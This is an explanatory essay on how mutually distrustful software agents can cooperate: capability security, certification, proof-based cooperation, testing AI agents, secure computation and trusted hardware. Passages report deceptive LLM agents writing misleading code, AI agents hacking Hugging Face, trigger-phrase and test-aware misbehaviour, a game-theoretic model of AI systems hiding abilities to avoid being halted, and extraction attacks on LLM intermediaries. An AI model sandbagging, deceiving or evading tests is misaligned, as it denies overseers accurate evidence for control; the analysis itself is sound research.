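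A similar dispute concerns confinement, which means preventing a program from passing on the information it is given. Military rules allow a program with secret clearance to send information to one with top secret clearance, but not the reverse. Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce these rules, because the program with lower clearance could send a capability up the permitted channel and the program with higher clearance could use it to send secrets back down.

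In Miller and Shapiro's design, a customer, Cassie, starts both programs herself. She gives the lower one an object that can only write to a shared variable and the higher one an object that can only read it. The variable accepts only whole numbers, so no capability can pass through it.

This design answers Boebert's argument only if Cassie knows that neither program already has a connection to the outside, which is why she starts them herself. Miller and Shapiro accept that she couldn't impose the rule on a program that was already running with connections of its own. They also leave out covert channels, in which a program signals indirectly, for example through the timing of its actions.

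Rees raised a more practical difficulty with revocation. W7 had no built-in way to revoke access, and although he thought a programmer could probably simulate one with memory cells, the owner would have to decide to do so when first granting access. Owners may most want to revoke access when they had not expected to. If Alice gave Bob's program a direct reference to her account because she trusted him completely, she cannot revoke that reference later. She could move her money to a new account, but then everyone else who uses the old one would need a new reference. Handing out a forwarder every time would avoid this problem but add some work to each grant.

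Auditing is also difficult. In 1984, Karger and Herbert wanted security officers to be able to list everyone with access to a compromised resource. A list of permissions for Alice's account would include her forwarder but not Bob's program, even though the program can spend her money. Miller and Shapiro point out that Alice makes the list incomplete by limiting Bob's access, as she should. Access lists also don't show who can reach a file through someone else's program. The officer still needs to know who has access, and in either kind of system that means studying how the programs in between behave.

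### What W7 left unsolved

Limits on access do not stop a partner from exhausting a machine's resources. Bob's program could slow Alice's machine without spending anything by sending her forwarder millions of requests that it refuses. To stop runaway programs, Rees favoured engines, which run a computation for a fixed time and then return control. But in the existing design, a hostile program could start engines inside engines until the outermost one, which should have priority, became very slow to respond. The design also didn't cover programs that were waiting for a device.

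To enforce memory quotas, Rees suggested that the system could record the owner on every object or give each owner a separate region of memory, but he had built neither.

Rees left open the question of who should answer for damage. The same question arises when a server carries out a client's harmful request, because it is unclear which of them should have checked that the request was safe. Alice's forwarder could log withdrawals, but she could learn from the log only that somebody used the reference she gave to Bob.

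A debugger could defeat even the protection that W7 did provide. The one in Scheme 48, the programming system that Rees built on W7, could look inside any procedure, so anyone allowed to use it could get past every boundary that the environments had set up. Rees could make the system secure by disabling the debugger, but he would have preferred one that showed users only what they were entitled to see.

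### Proofs and failures

The forwarder and the membrane are short programs, so researchers can try to prove that they work. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017), did this for sealing, the caretaker and the membrane in a small model programming language. They checked all their proofs with the proof-checking program Coq. In their main theorem, a programmer writes down conditions that should always hold at certain points in the trusted code. If the programmer can prove that this code only hands out values that are safe to share, then no outside code can make any of the conditions fail, a property called robust safety.

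In one example, the trusted code lets outsiders read and write a number that must be even whenever they see it. It switches off their access, sets the number to 1, sets it back to 0, and switches their access on again. The theorem guarantees that outsiders never see the 1, no matter what they do or when.

In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray tested particular implementations with a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a small model. He tested them in a programming language where only one object runs at a time and in an operating system where many run at once. The untrusted objects could do anything the setting allowed. In both settings, the basic membrane stopped them from obtaining direct references.

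Revocation worked in the language but not in the operating system. In the failing sequence, the membrane receives a message and checks that the switch is on. The owner then turns the switch off and gets confirmation, but the membrane still forwards the message because it has already checked the switch.

One version of the sealer and unsealer failed more seriously in the operating system. The unsealer opens a sealed box by emptying a shared storage slot, making the box put its contents there, and then reading the slot. Murray's model checker found that one party can give the unsealer an object that isn't a sealed box. If another party happens to activate a real box after the unsealer empties the slot but before it reads it, the unsealer reads that box's contents and returns them to the first party. In the language setting, this version was secure once Murray had ruled out a sequence of calls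 that real languages of this kind don't allow. He stresses that his results apply to these implementations, and that a different sealer might work in an operating system.

Alice's forwarder could fail in the same way as the revocable membrane. If Bob's program sends two requests for 15 at once, and the forwarder checks both before subtracting either, both pass and Alice loses 30.

A lock solves this by making the forwarder finish one request before it starts the next. Swasey and colleagues include one in their caretaker, where turning the switch also requires the lock. But if the resource never finishes handling a request, the lock stays closed and the owner can't switch off access. Their proofs don't rule this out, because they cover what happens if a call finishes but don't guarantee that it will. A complete defence would therefore also need a way to halt programs, which Rees left for later.

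### Where programmers have used capabilities

By 1996, Rees's system, Scheme 48, was running four mobile robots at Cornell that novice student programmers could not damage by mistake. It could also run programs that strangers sent over the web, in an environment with most dangerous operations removed.

Murray lists EROS and seL4 among the operating systems built on the object-capability model, and E, Joe-E and Caja among the programming languages. Miller's dissertation presents E, which extends references across a network and uses cryptography to stop one machine from forging a reference to an object on another. Miller also describes CapDesk, an experimental desktop written in E, as a demonstration that users could run ordinary applications with least authority.

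The web brought these patterns to many more programmers, because web pages often combine code from several sources that have no reason to trust each other. By 2017, according to Swasey and colleagues, Google's Caja and Yahoo's ADsafe were rewriting untrusted JavaScript into a safer subset of the language and wrapping the libraries it could use. Caja relied on membranes. JavaScript had almost no built-in way to make an object's data private, so programmers hid the data in a function's environment, much as Rees had done in Scheme.

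## Can an agent check a partner before relying on it?

Limits on access don't stop Bart's program from copying the list it sorts. Lisa would like to check the program for this before running it, but Bart wants to keep his source code private. Rees gets around this with a third person, Ned, whom they both trust.

### Ned's certificate

Ned runs a "safe compilation" service:

1. Bart sends Ned his source code, on condition that Ned doesn't show it to Lisa.
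2. Ned's service analyses the code to see whether the program might pass its input to Bart or anyone else.
3. If the code passes, Ned compiles it himself and starts the program in a fresh environment.
4. Ned publishes the resulting sorting procedure in Marge's shared directory.
5. Lisa looks it up, checks that Ned published it, and runs it on her list.

Ned has to compile the code himself, because if he only read it, Bart could show him a clean version and give Lisa a program compiled from different code.

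Step 5 would have failed with Marge's original directory, because its entries didn't record who published them. Bart could have published his copying program under the name "safe-sort". Marge fixes this by giving each user a separate publishing procedure that labels every entry with that user's name. Bart's environment has no reference to Ned's procedure, so Bart can't label an entry as Ned's.

Lisa can run a certified program at full speed, with no supervisor program watching it. The drawback is that Bart must get the certificate, and may even have to rewrite a harmless program so that it passes.

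### Why no test for harmlessness is exact

No test can pass every harmless program and fail every harmful one. Suppose Ned had such a test, a program that always gives an answer. Bart could write a sorting program that contains a copy of the test and starts by running it on its own text. If the answer is "harmful", the sorting program sorts the list and does nothing else. If the answer is "harmless", it sends the list to Bart. Either way, the test is wrong. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

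Ned can still use a cautious test, which sometimes rejects harmless programs but never passes a harmful one. Rees's simplest test rejects any program that contains an assignment to a memory cell. It rejects Bart's copying program, which stores the list in a cell, but it also rejects a harmless program that counts its own comparisons in a cell and throws the count away at the end.

Scheme 48 allowed a less crude test. Its programs are built from modules, and a module passes if every module it uses either passes the same test or is on a list that Ned assumes to be safe. Standard Scheme isn't on that list because it makes leaks too easy. Rees replaced it with a restricted version, in which a module's permanent names can refer only to procedures and to data that can't change. A program can still change temporary data while it sorts, but it has nowhere to keep a copy afterwards. Rees also removed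 assignment to variables. This excludes more programs than necessary, but he had no time to change the compiler.

These tests look only for leaks. A program that passes may still sort the list wrongly or run forever.

### Seals

Marge's labels help only with programs that Lisa gets from the directory. If Bart hands her the certified program directly, she needs a mark attached to the program itself. Ned can use a sealer and an unsealer like the accounting office's. He keeps the sealer to himself and gives the unsealer to anyone who asks, along with a third procedure that tests whether a capsule is genuine.

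Lisa can now accept a capsule from Bart or a stranger and check that it is genuine before she opens it. Rees compares this to a digital signature. A genuine capsule shows that Ned sealed this program, which is only as reassuring as Ned's test. If he later finds a mistake in the test, the capsules he has already handed out still count as genuine.

### Replacing the certifier with a proof

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, removes the need for Ned. Lisa publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. Bart sends her the machine code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Lisa's computer derives a logical statement from the code that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. It then checks that Bart's proof proves that statement.

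If somebody alters the code on the way, the proof will usually no longer fit and Lisa will reject the program. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys her policy, so she can run it anyway. She doesn't need to know who wrote the program or trust them, but she does have to trust her proof checker and the software that derives the statement, and she must have written the right policy. Finding a proof can be hard, but that is Bart's job, and checking one is mechanical. Turing's result still applies, so Bart may have a harmless program and be unable to find a proof for it.

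Proofs can also cover the software that everyone else's safety depends on. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, a capability-based kernel, always behave as a more abstract specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. It took about twenty person-years, including the development of methods and tools, compared with about two for the kernel itself. That much work may be reasonable for a kernel that many people rely on, but it would be too much for Bart's sorting program.

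### Programs that read each other

So far Lisa has checked what a program could do to her, but she might also want to check whether a partner will do its share. In the prisoner's dilemma, knowing this is not enough to secure cooperation, because each player still does better by defecting. Programs that can read each other can avoid this problem by making their own cooperation depend on what the other's text contains.

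Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both open it and 1 if neither does. If only one opens it, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each submits a program to a shared computer, where the programs can read each other's text before choosing. Now suppose both submit this:

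*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other's program defects and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Submitting this program is also safe, because it never cooperates with a program that defects. The programmers play only once and need no reputation or later punishment, but they must trust the computer to run the same texts that it lets the programs read.

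Tennenholtz extends the idea to any number of players. Their programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what he could get if the others tried to minimize his payoff. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs limit him to that amount. The possible equilibria include bad ones, such as two programs that always defect, so letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

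Matching texts is also brittle, because an extra space in one program makes both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a population of such programs would split into cliques that all defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to vet each one. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

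### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues use a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about programs. If the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

The outcome is less clear when two FairBots meet. Each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, so mutual defection looks as plausible as mutual cooperation. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

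1. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates. Each therefore cooperates, which makes S true.
2. This follows from the texts of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove it too. That is, it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever Peano arithmetic proves this about a statement, it also proves the statement itself. So it proves S.
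4. Both FairBots find the proof they need and cooperate.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so it also works for FairBots in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators, so it is safe for its owner but not for a naive partner.

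These programs may search for a proof forever, but a practical version has to stop at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two of these FairBots cooperate if the limit is large enough, and defect if it is too small for them to complete any proof. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), how large the limit must be is still an open problem.

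These arguments are easy to get wrong by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, to establish what particular pairs of programs with limited budgets do when they meet. The outcome for some pairs is still unknown. A program of this kind defects when its search for a proof fails, so predicting its behaviour can require proving that no short proof exists. Nobody knows whether a proof system can always do this within the same budget.

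Levine also describes a simpler approach based on simulation. The program usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but with a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without simulating. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends, after about 20 runs on average, with one that cooperates without simulating. Every program in the chain copies that choice, so both cooperate. A program that always defects can exploit this to get 5 in about one game out of twenty, but it gets 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

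### Language models as readers of code

Searching for proofs is impractical for most real programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters, which read a partner's program and predict how it will behave, though these predictions are useful only if they are usually right.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed comments and disguised class names so that the models could not rely on clues such as a program's name. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.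 The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

This accuracy is impressive for a quick reading, but Lisa would need better, because she could tolerate only a 1% risk of a leak. The test may also overstate the models' accuracy, since the programs came from a public research library and weren't written to mislead readers.

In a second experiment, agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote the programs themselves and rewrote them over ten rounds, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead the opponent. Yet they didn't score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a moderate number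 of points to the other two types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. So honest agents may not take over even when every program is open to inspection, and the result depends on the game.

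### Checking the model itself

Lisa can read the programs these agents wrote, but the agents themselves are much harder to read. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and Ned could have all of them and still not know what the model will do with Lisa's list. According to Levine, even the engineers who design such systems often can't follow their thinking except by reading the chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons. The researchers who investigated how AI agents hacked the site Hugging Face in July 2026 relied on this text. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

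The agent can get around this by writing an ordinary program to handle Lisa's data. Ned can then inspect the program, whether or not he trusts the model that wrote it. This works for sorting a list, but not for a task whose steps depend on judgement.

Otherwise Lisa has to rely on behavioural tests. An agent that misbehaves 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so Lisa needs about 300 clean tests to be reasonably confident that the risk is below 1%. If she first limits the agent's access, so that her possible loss is small enough for her to accept a 20% risk, she needs only 14 clean tests for the same confidence (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04).

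The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase will pass any number of tests that leave the phrase out, and one that can recognise a test can behave well until the test ends.

Lisa also needs to know that the model she deals with is the one that passed, because its operator could submit a careful model for testing and then run a cheaper one. To let her detect this, Ned can publish a fingerprint of the tested model, a short number calculated from its weights that in practice changes if anyone alters them. Suitable hardware can then sign a statement that it has loaded weights with this fingerprint. This serves the same purpose as Ned compiling Bart's program himself.

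But the same model can behave very differently with other instructions or tools, so the fingerprint should cover those too. It can't cover the messages and documents that the agent will read later. It is also as brittle as comparing program texts, because even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, and Ned then has to decide whether to test again.

### When it pays to hide an ability

Testing is even harder when the system benefits from doing badly. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines this problem as part of a larger argument about whether humans and AI will stay useful to each other. In his model, an AI system is either highly capable or not, and either aligned with human interests or misaligned, and the two traits are independent. A highly capable system can show its ability in a test or hide it, though hiding lowers its payoff. The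 humans see the result, or catch the system hiding, and then decide whether to halt it or let it continue.

Suppose halting gives everyone 0. Letting a system continue gives the humans 5 if it is weak, 10 if it is capable and aligned, and −30 if it is capable and misaligned. If half of the capable systems are misaligned, the humans can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 from letting a capable system continue, so they halt any system they know to be capable.

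Suppose any system gains 10 by continuing and loses 1 by hiding its ability, and the test catches 20% of those that hide. A capable and misaligned system gets 0 if it shows its ability, because the humans halt it. If it hides, it gets 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. A capable and aligned system gets at least as much by hiding, since it also values the benefit it would bring to humans. Both therefore hide, so catching a system hiding its ability does not help the humans determine whether it is misaligned.

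The humans still let apparently weak systems continue if capable ones are rare enough. In this example, the limit on the share of capable systems is 5/(5 + 0.8 × 10), or about 38%. If 20% are capable, the humans get 2.4 on average, instead of the 4 they would get if every system were honest. Above the limit, Mohseni's model has no stable outcome in which each side always makes the same choice.

The result holds when the burden of hiding is less than (1 − d)V, where d is the chance of detection and V is what the system gains by continuing. In the example, better tests would remove misaligned systems' incentive to hide only if they caught more than 90% of cases. Evidence about alignment could help more. If the humans had good reason to think that fewer than 25% of capable systems were misaligned, they would gain on average by letting capable systems continue, and those systems would have no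 reason to hide. This fits Mohseni's advice not to base the decision to halt on capability alone.

The weakest assumption is that an aligned system will deceive people whenever it expects a good result. If developers could train systems to treat deception as very bad in itself, hiding would no longer be worthwhile. Mohseni cites research by van der Weij and colleagues showing that people can make language models deliberately underperform on ability tests. This shows that such systems can hide an ability, but not that they would choose to.

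In ordinary trade, though, an agent that wants Lisa's business often gains by looking capable, and may exaggerate its abilities. It has a reason to look weak only if she gives more access to agents that seem less able to misuse it.

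## How can agents use each other's secrets without revealing them?

Checks and limits on access still leave some risk that Bart's program will copy Lisa's list, and she can't take back a copied secret. Schroeder set this problem aside in 1972.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem of confining a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. According to the paper, a service that leaks confidential data generally leaves no sign of the leak.

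### Confining a program

A program can leak its input in obvious ways, such as by saving it in a file that its author reads later or by sending a message to another program. The system can prevent these leaks by giving the program no access to shared files or other programs.

Covert channels, which Miller and Shapiro left out of their design, are harder to close. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* lists system load, locks and power consumption among the mechanisms for them. In the timing example from *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, one program varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program reads the signal from the machine's performance.

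Such a channel may be slow, but many secrets are short enough to leak through it quickly. A 16-digit card number takes about 54 yes-or-no signals, so a channel that carries one signal a second could leak it in under a minute. A list of 1,000 card numbers would take 15 hours. Stopping the program as soon as it has sorted the list would therefore protect most of the numbers, though perhaps not all.

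*Making Computers Keep Secrets* (Rotenberg, 1973) describes a design meant to prevent every unauthorised release of information. The design attached restrictions to the information, so that they still applied when a program copied it or combined it with other data. Rotenberg concluded that complete prevention was impossible, because a cleverly written program could still signal to a person through the timing of the system's actions. His design could detect such signals and stop the program, but it could not prevent someone from photographing the screen.

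Miller describes a way to close the ordinary routes without anyone reading the program. Bart gives his code to a factory builder, a service he and Lisa both trust, and it creates a factory for his program. Lisa asks the builder to confirm that the factory is genuine. The factory then starts a fresh instance of the program for her, which holds only the references she supplies. Even if the program stores her list in a memory cell, Bart has no reference to that cell and cannot get one. Rees's simplest test would have rejected such a program. The factory also hides Bart's code from Lisa.

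This only works if neither controls the machine. If the factory runs on Bart's computer, he can read Lisa's list from its memory, or install a false factory builder that confirms whatever he likes. If it runs on Lisa's computer, she can read his code. They could use a machine owned by someone they both trust, as they did with Marge's. Otherwise they need a method that never puts the secrets together in one place, or a machine that even its owner can't inspect.

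### Adding up budgets in secret

Secure multi-party computation allows several parties to compute a result from their private inputs without showing them to anyone. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol want to know how much they could spend on a joint project without revealing their individual budgets, which are 30, 50 and 20. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, which works as long as the true total is below 1,000.

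1. Each of them splits their budget into three shares. They pick two shares at random between 0 and 999, then choose the third so that the last three digits of the sum equal the budget.
2. Each keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each adds up the three shares they now hold and announces the last three digits.
4. They add the three announced numbers and again keep the last three digits.

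| | Alice holds | Bob holds | Carol holds | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's shares (budget 30) | 417 | 902 | 711 | 2,030 |
| Bob's shares (budget 50) | 268 | 95 | 687 | 1,050 |
| Carol's shares (budget 20) | 806 | 533 | 681 | 2,020 |
| Sum of the column | 1,491 | 1,530 | 2,079 | |
| Announced | 491 | 530 | 79 | |

The announced numbers add up to 1,100, and the last three digits give 100, which is 30 + 50 + 20.

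Bob sees only one of Alice's shares, 902. For every possible budget, exactly 1,000 combinations of her other two shares are consistent with 902, so he learns nothing about her budget from that share. He can subtract the shares he knows from the numbers that Alice and Carol announced, but each result is still the sum of one of Alice's shares and one of Carol's. From these sums he learns that Alice and Carol have 50 between them, which he could work out anyway from the total and his own budget.

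The method can't hide what the result reveals. If only Alice and Bob take part, the total is 80, and Alice can subtract her own 30 to find Bob's budget. She could do this even if an honest intermediary did the sum for them. With three parties, Bob and Carol can share their budgets and subtract the combined 70 from the total to find Alice's 30. If Alice and Bob repeat the calculation without Carol, the drop in the total equals her budget.

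The method also doesn't check that the inputs are true. Carol could enter 400, and the others would plan to spend money that doesn't exist. In this simple version, whoever announces last can also produce any total they like by changing their number. Stronger versions catch this cheating but need more computation and communication.

Similar methods can compute much more than sums. In 1982, Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. But the parties must first express the task as a circuit of simple steps, and the time needed grows with the size of the circuit, so running a language model this way is very slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that needs about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate,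 a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours.

### Hardware that its owner can't look into

A trusted execution environment is a protected area inside a computer. It encrypts its memory and shuts out all other software, including the operating system. Lisa could send her list to such an area on Bart's computer, after encrypting the list so that only the program inside can read it.

First she needs to know which program that is. As with Ned's tested model, the hardware can sign a fingerprint of the program together with a random number that she sends. The signed statement is called an attestation, and the random number stops Bart from reusing an old one. In benchmarks cited by Duddu and He, running a model inside this kind of hardware added less than 7% overhead, far less than multi-party computation adds.

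Lisa still has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip properly and kept its signing keys secret. Somebody like Ned still has to check that the program is harmless, because an attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe. An outsider may also be able to work out a secret through side channels, such as the chip's timing, power use or radiation. Duddu and He acknowledge that researchers have found several such attacks on trusted hardware, but they leave defences outside the scope of their work.

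Graphics chips, which run most language models, have also had security gaps. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, wrote that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no mechanism to keep data in memory confidential or to ensure that no data remained after a job. Operators had to isolate the chips and switch them off and on between jobs.

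### Who guards the intermediary?

Trusted hardware replaces trust in Bart with trust in a chip manufacturer. In *Computer Systems Established, Maintained, and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, Chaum (1979) proposed that groups who distrust each other should build and repair the computer together. He developed the idea in his 1982 dissertation of nearly the same title. One of his examples was a bank's computer, which the bank's customers and the Federal Reserve need to trust as well as the bank. The bank doesn't want to lose its records, the Federal Reserve needs to know the total of the balances, and customers want to know who has looked at theirs.

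In Chaum's design, encryption protects all stored and transmitted data, so the groups need to secure only a small "vault" that contains the processor and its fast memory. Everyone inspects the vault before they seal it. If somebody later tries to open it, it destroys the information inside.

He suggested two ways to build a vault that all the groups can trust. Each group could supply one part, with the parts arranged so that a group that trusts its own part can trust the whole vault. Or the groups could pick components at random, in public, from a large store of identical ones. A saboteur would then have to tamper with many components to have a good chance of getting a bad one into the vault, and inspectors would probably notice. For example, if half the components are bad, the chance that ten picked at random all pass a reliable inspection is about 1 in 1,000.

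Somebody must also be able to restart a vault after a failure, and Chaum gave this power to a set of trustees. They could abuse it, so he proposed a network of vaults that records the trustees' security-relevant actions and prevents them from abusing their power without advance notice. The scheme still depends on the groups agreeing on a design.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) divide trust in a similar way in *NDAI Agreements*. (This is Andrew Miller, not the Miller who wrote *Robust Composition*.) They split a secret into shares and store these in trusted hardware from several providers, so that nobody can reconstruct the secret without breaking into the hardware of a certain number of providers.

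### A language model in the middle

Suppose two research groups want to find out whether they are working on the same question without showing each other their plans. A human colleague could compare the plans, but might remember them or talk about them. Multi-party computation wouldn't work either, because nobody can turn "the same question" into a circuit. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as the intermediary. The groups agree in advance on the model, its instructions, the kind of input it accepts and the answers it may give, which here could be only yes or no.

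Restricting the answers limits how much each one can reveal, but several answers together can reveal much more. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a number between one and a million, so the parties also need to agree on how many questions each may ask.

The proposal assumes that the model keeps nothing from one session to the next, that the parties can check that everything runs as agreed, and that the model is honest and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues accepted that these conditions could be only partly met. Two of their aims also conflict, because the parties can fully check a model only if its weights are public, but public weights let an attacker test inputs in private until one tricks the model.

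In a first test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to check solutions to a simple puzzle, which was to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Its answers were right only 35% of the time. That model is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It wrote correct code for the check more often, which suggests leaving tasks with exact rules to ordinary programs.

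Duddu and He built a working version in 2026, using an Nvidia H100 and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, a party supplied a document containing sensitive details such as names and places, and others asked questions about it. With protected hardware alone, outsiders could not read the document, but the models repeated the sensitive details word for word in 57% to 100% of cases when asked questions designed to extract them.

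Duddu and He added two defences. They trained the models to resist such questions and had another model, Qwen3-8B, check every answer and rewrite any that leaked information. Together these cut word-for-word leaks under attack to about 1%, and leaks that included paraphrases and hints to between 1% and 3%. The highest average rate in any of their three tasks was about 5%.

That is a large improvement, but it would not meet Lisa's 1% limit. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, he has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts.

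The true rates may be higher. Duddu and He counted only details that an automatic tool had already marked as sensitive. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge whether the checked answers still leaked paraphrases, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the checker.

The defences made answers slower. A model alone took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document, compared with about 11 seconds with the check and about 40 when the answer needed rewriting. The attestations added less than 0.2% to the time. The models also did worse on unrelated tests of knowledge and common sense, by up to 5.3 percentage points.

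Duddu and He also had to deal with a timing channel. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer, so an observer could use the response time to estimate, for example, how many items two private lists have in common. To prevent this, they made the model always produce the same number of tokens by padding shorter answers.

Database searches leaked information in another way: the records the model opened revealed what the question was about. Duddu and He had the model read every record for every search, which cut an observer's chance of guessing a relevant record from 63% to 5%. The amount of work grows with the size of the database, however, and they consider the method impractical for more than about 100,000 records.

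### Showing an invention before selling it

An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, and once he has seen it he may no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Contracts and patents help, but the inventor has to notice the theft, prove it and go to court.

She could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But then the buyer has to think of the right statements to ask about. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer pays for an elephant, thinking it is a forklift, because he has proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds and burns very little gasoline.

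Under one proposal, AI agents would examine an entire invention inside trusted hardware. The inventor tells her agent about the invention, and the investor gives his agent a spending limit. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything. A human expert couldn't replace the investor's agent, because he would remember what he had seen.

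Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. With no protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps her 40, while the investor gets nothing. In the protected negotiation, a deal creates an extra 60. The model assumes the agents split this equally, so the investor pays the inventor 70 and keeps a profit of 30.

The model depends on the hardware being secure, which is less plausible for very valuable secrets because a thief has more reason to break in. If an idea's value is above some threshold, the inventor should reveal only part of it. That threshold depends on how many hardware providers would have to collude, how likely a break-in is to be detected, and how severe the penalty is.

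The agents must also be able to judge what the invention is worth. They can make mistakes, though the investor's spending limit restricts how much he can overpay. But Stephenson and colleagues assume that the errors don't grow with the invention's complexity, and the most original ideas may be the hardest to value. Deletion can't hide the outcome, since an investor whose agent walks away knows that the two agents could not agree on a price.

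Even if the hardware is secure, the inventor's agent has to believe that it is. A language model can't sense what machine it is running on, so it has to rely on the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026, *Security awareness in LLM agents*) became interested in this problem after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy. They had expected protected negotiations to help AI players form alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

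They then gave ten language models the role of an inventor's agent and had an investor's agent ask about the invention. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed). The average score over 2,000 runs was 0.30 when the agents read that they were not running in protected hardware, and 0.45 when they read that they were. When the agents could also call a tool to check the attestation, the average was 0.47 if the check passed and 0.09 if it failed.

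All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a successful check, seven disclosed more than they did with the written claim alone, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The protected hardware and the attestations were simulated. Bottazzi and Park also assume that an agent that discloses more is more confident that it is safe, which may not be true of every model.

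The models' response to an unsupported claim is a security problem because anyone who controls an agent's input can tell the agent that it is running in protected hardware. An inventor can guard against this by having an ordinary program check the attestation and giving the agent her secret only if the check passes. But this doesn't guarantee a deal, because the agent may still refuse to show the investor what he needs to see.

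## How can two parties trade when neither wants to go first?

In the protected negotiation between the inventor and the investor, trusted hardware released the invention and the payment together. Most trades have no such hardware. Suppose Alice has agreed to pay Bob 100 for a digital concert ticket. Whichever of them goes first, the other can keep both the money and the ticket. Fair exchange is the problem of making sure that either both sides get what they were promised or neither does.

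In *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985) set two requirements for a protocol that two people use to exchange signatures on a contract. If both follow the protocol, each must end up with the other's signature. If only one follows it, the other must not be able to get that person's signature without giving their own. A protocol in which nobody sends anything meets only the second requirement.

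### Why somebody always goes last

Suppose Alice and Bob send each other messages in turn. At the start, neither can produce the other's signature, and by the end both can. A message adds only to what its recipient knows, so the first message that gives either of them the other's signature leaves its sender without the recipient's signature. If Bob sent that message, Alice can stop replying and keep a contract that binds only him. This can happen even if every message arrives, so a better network doesn't help, as a post in the mailing-list thread *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol* points out.

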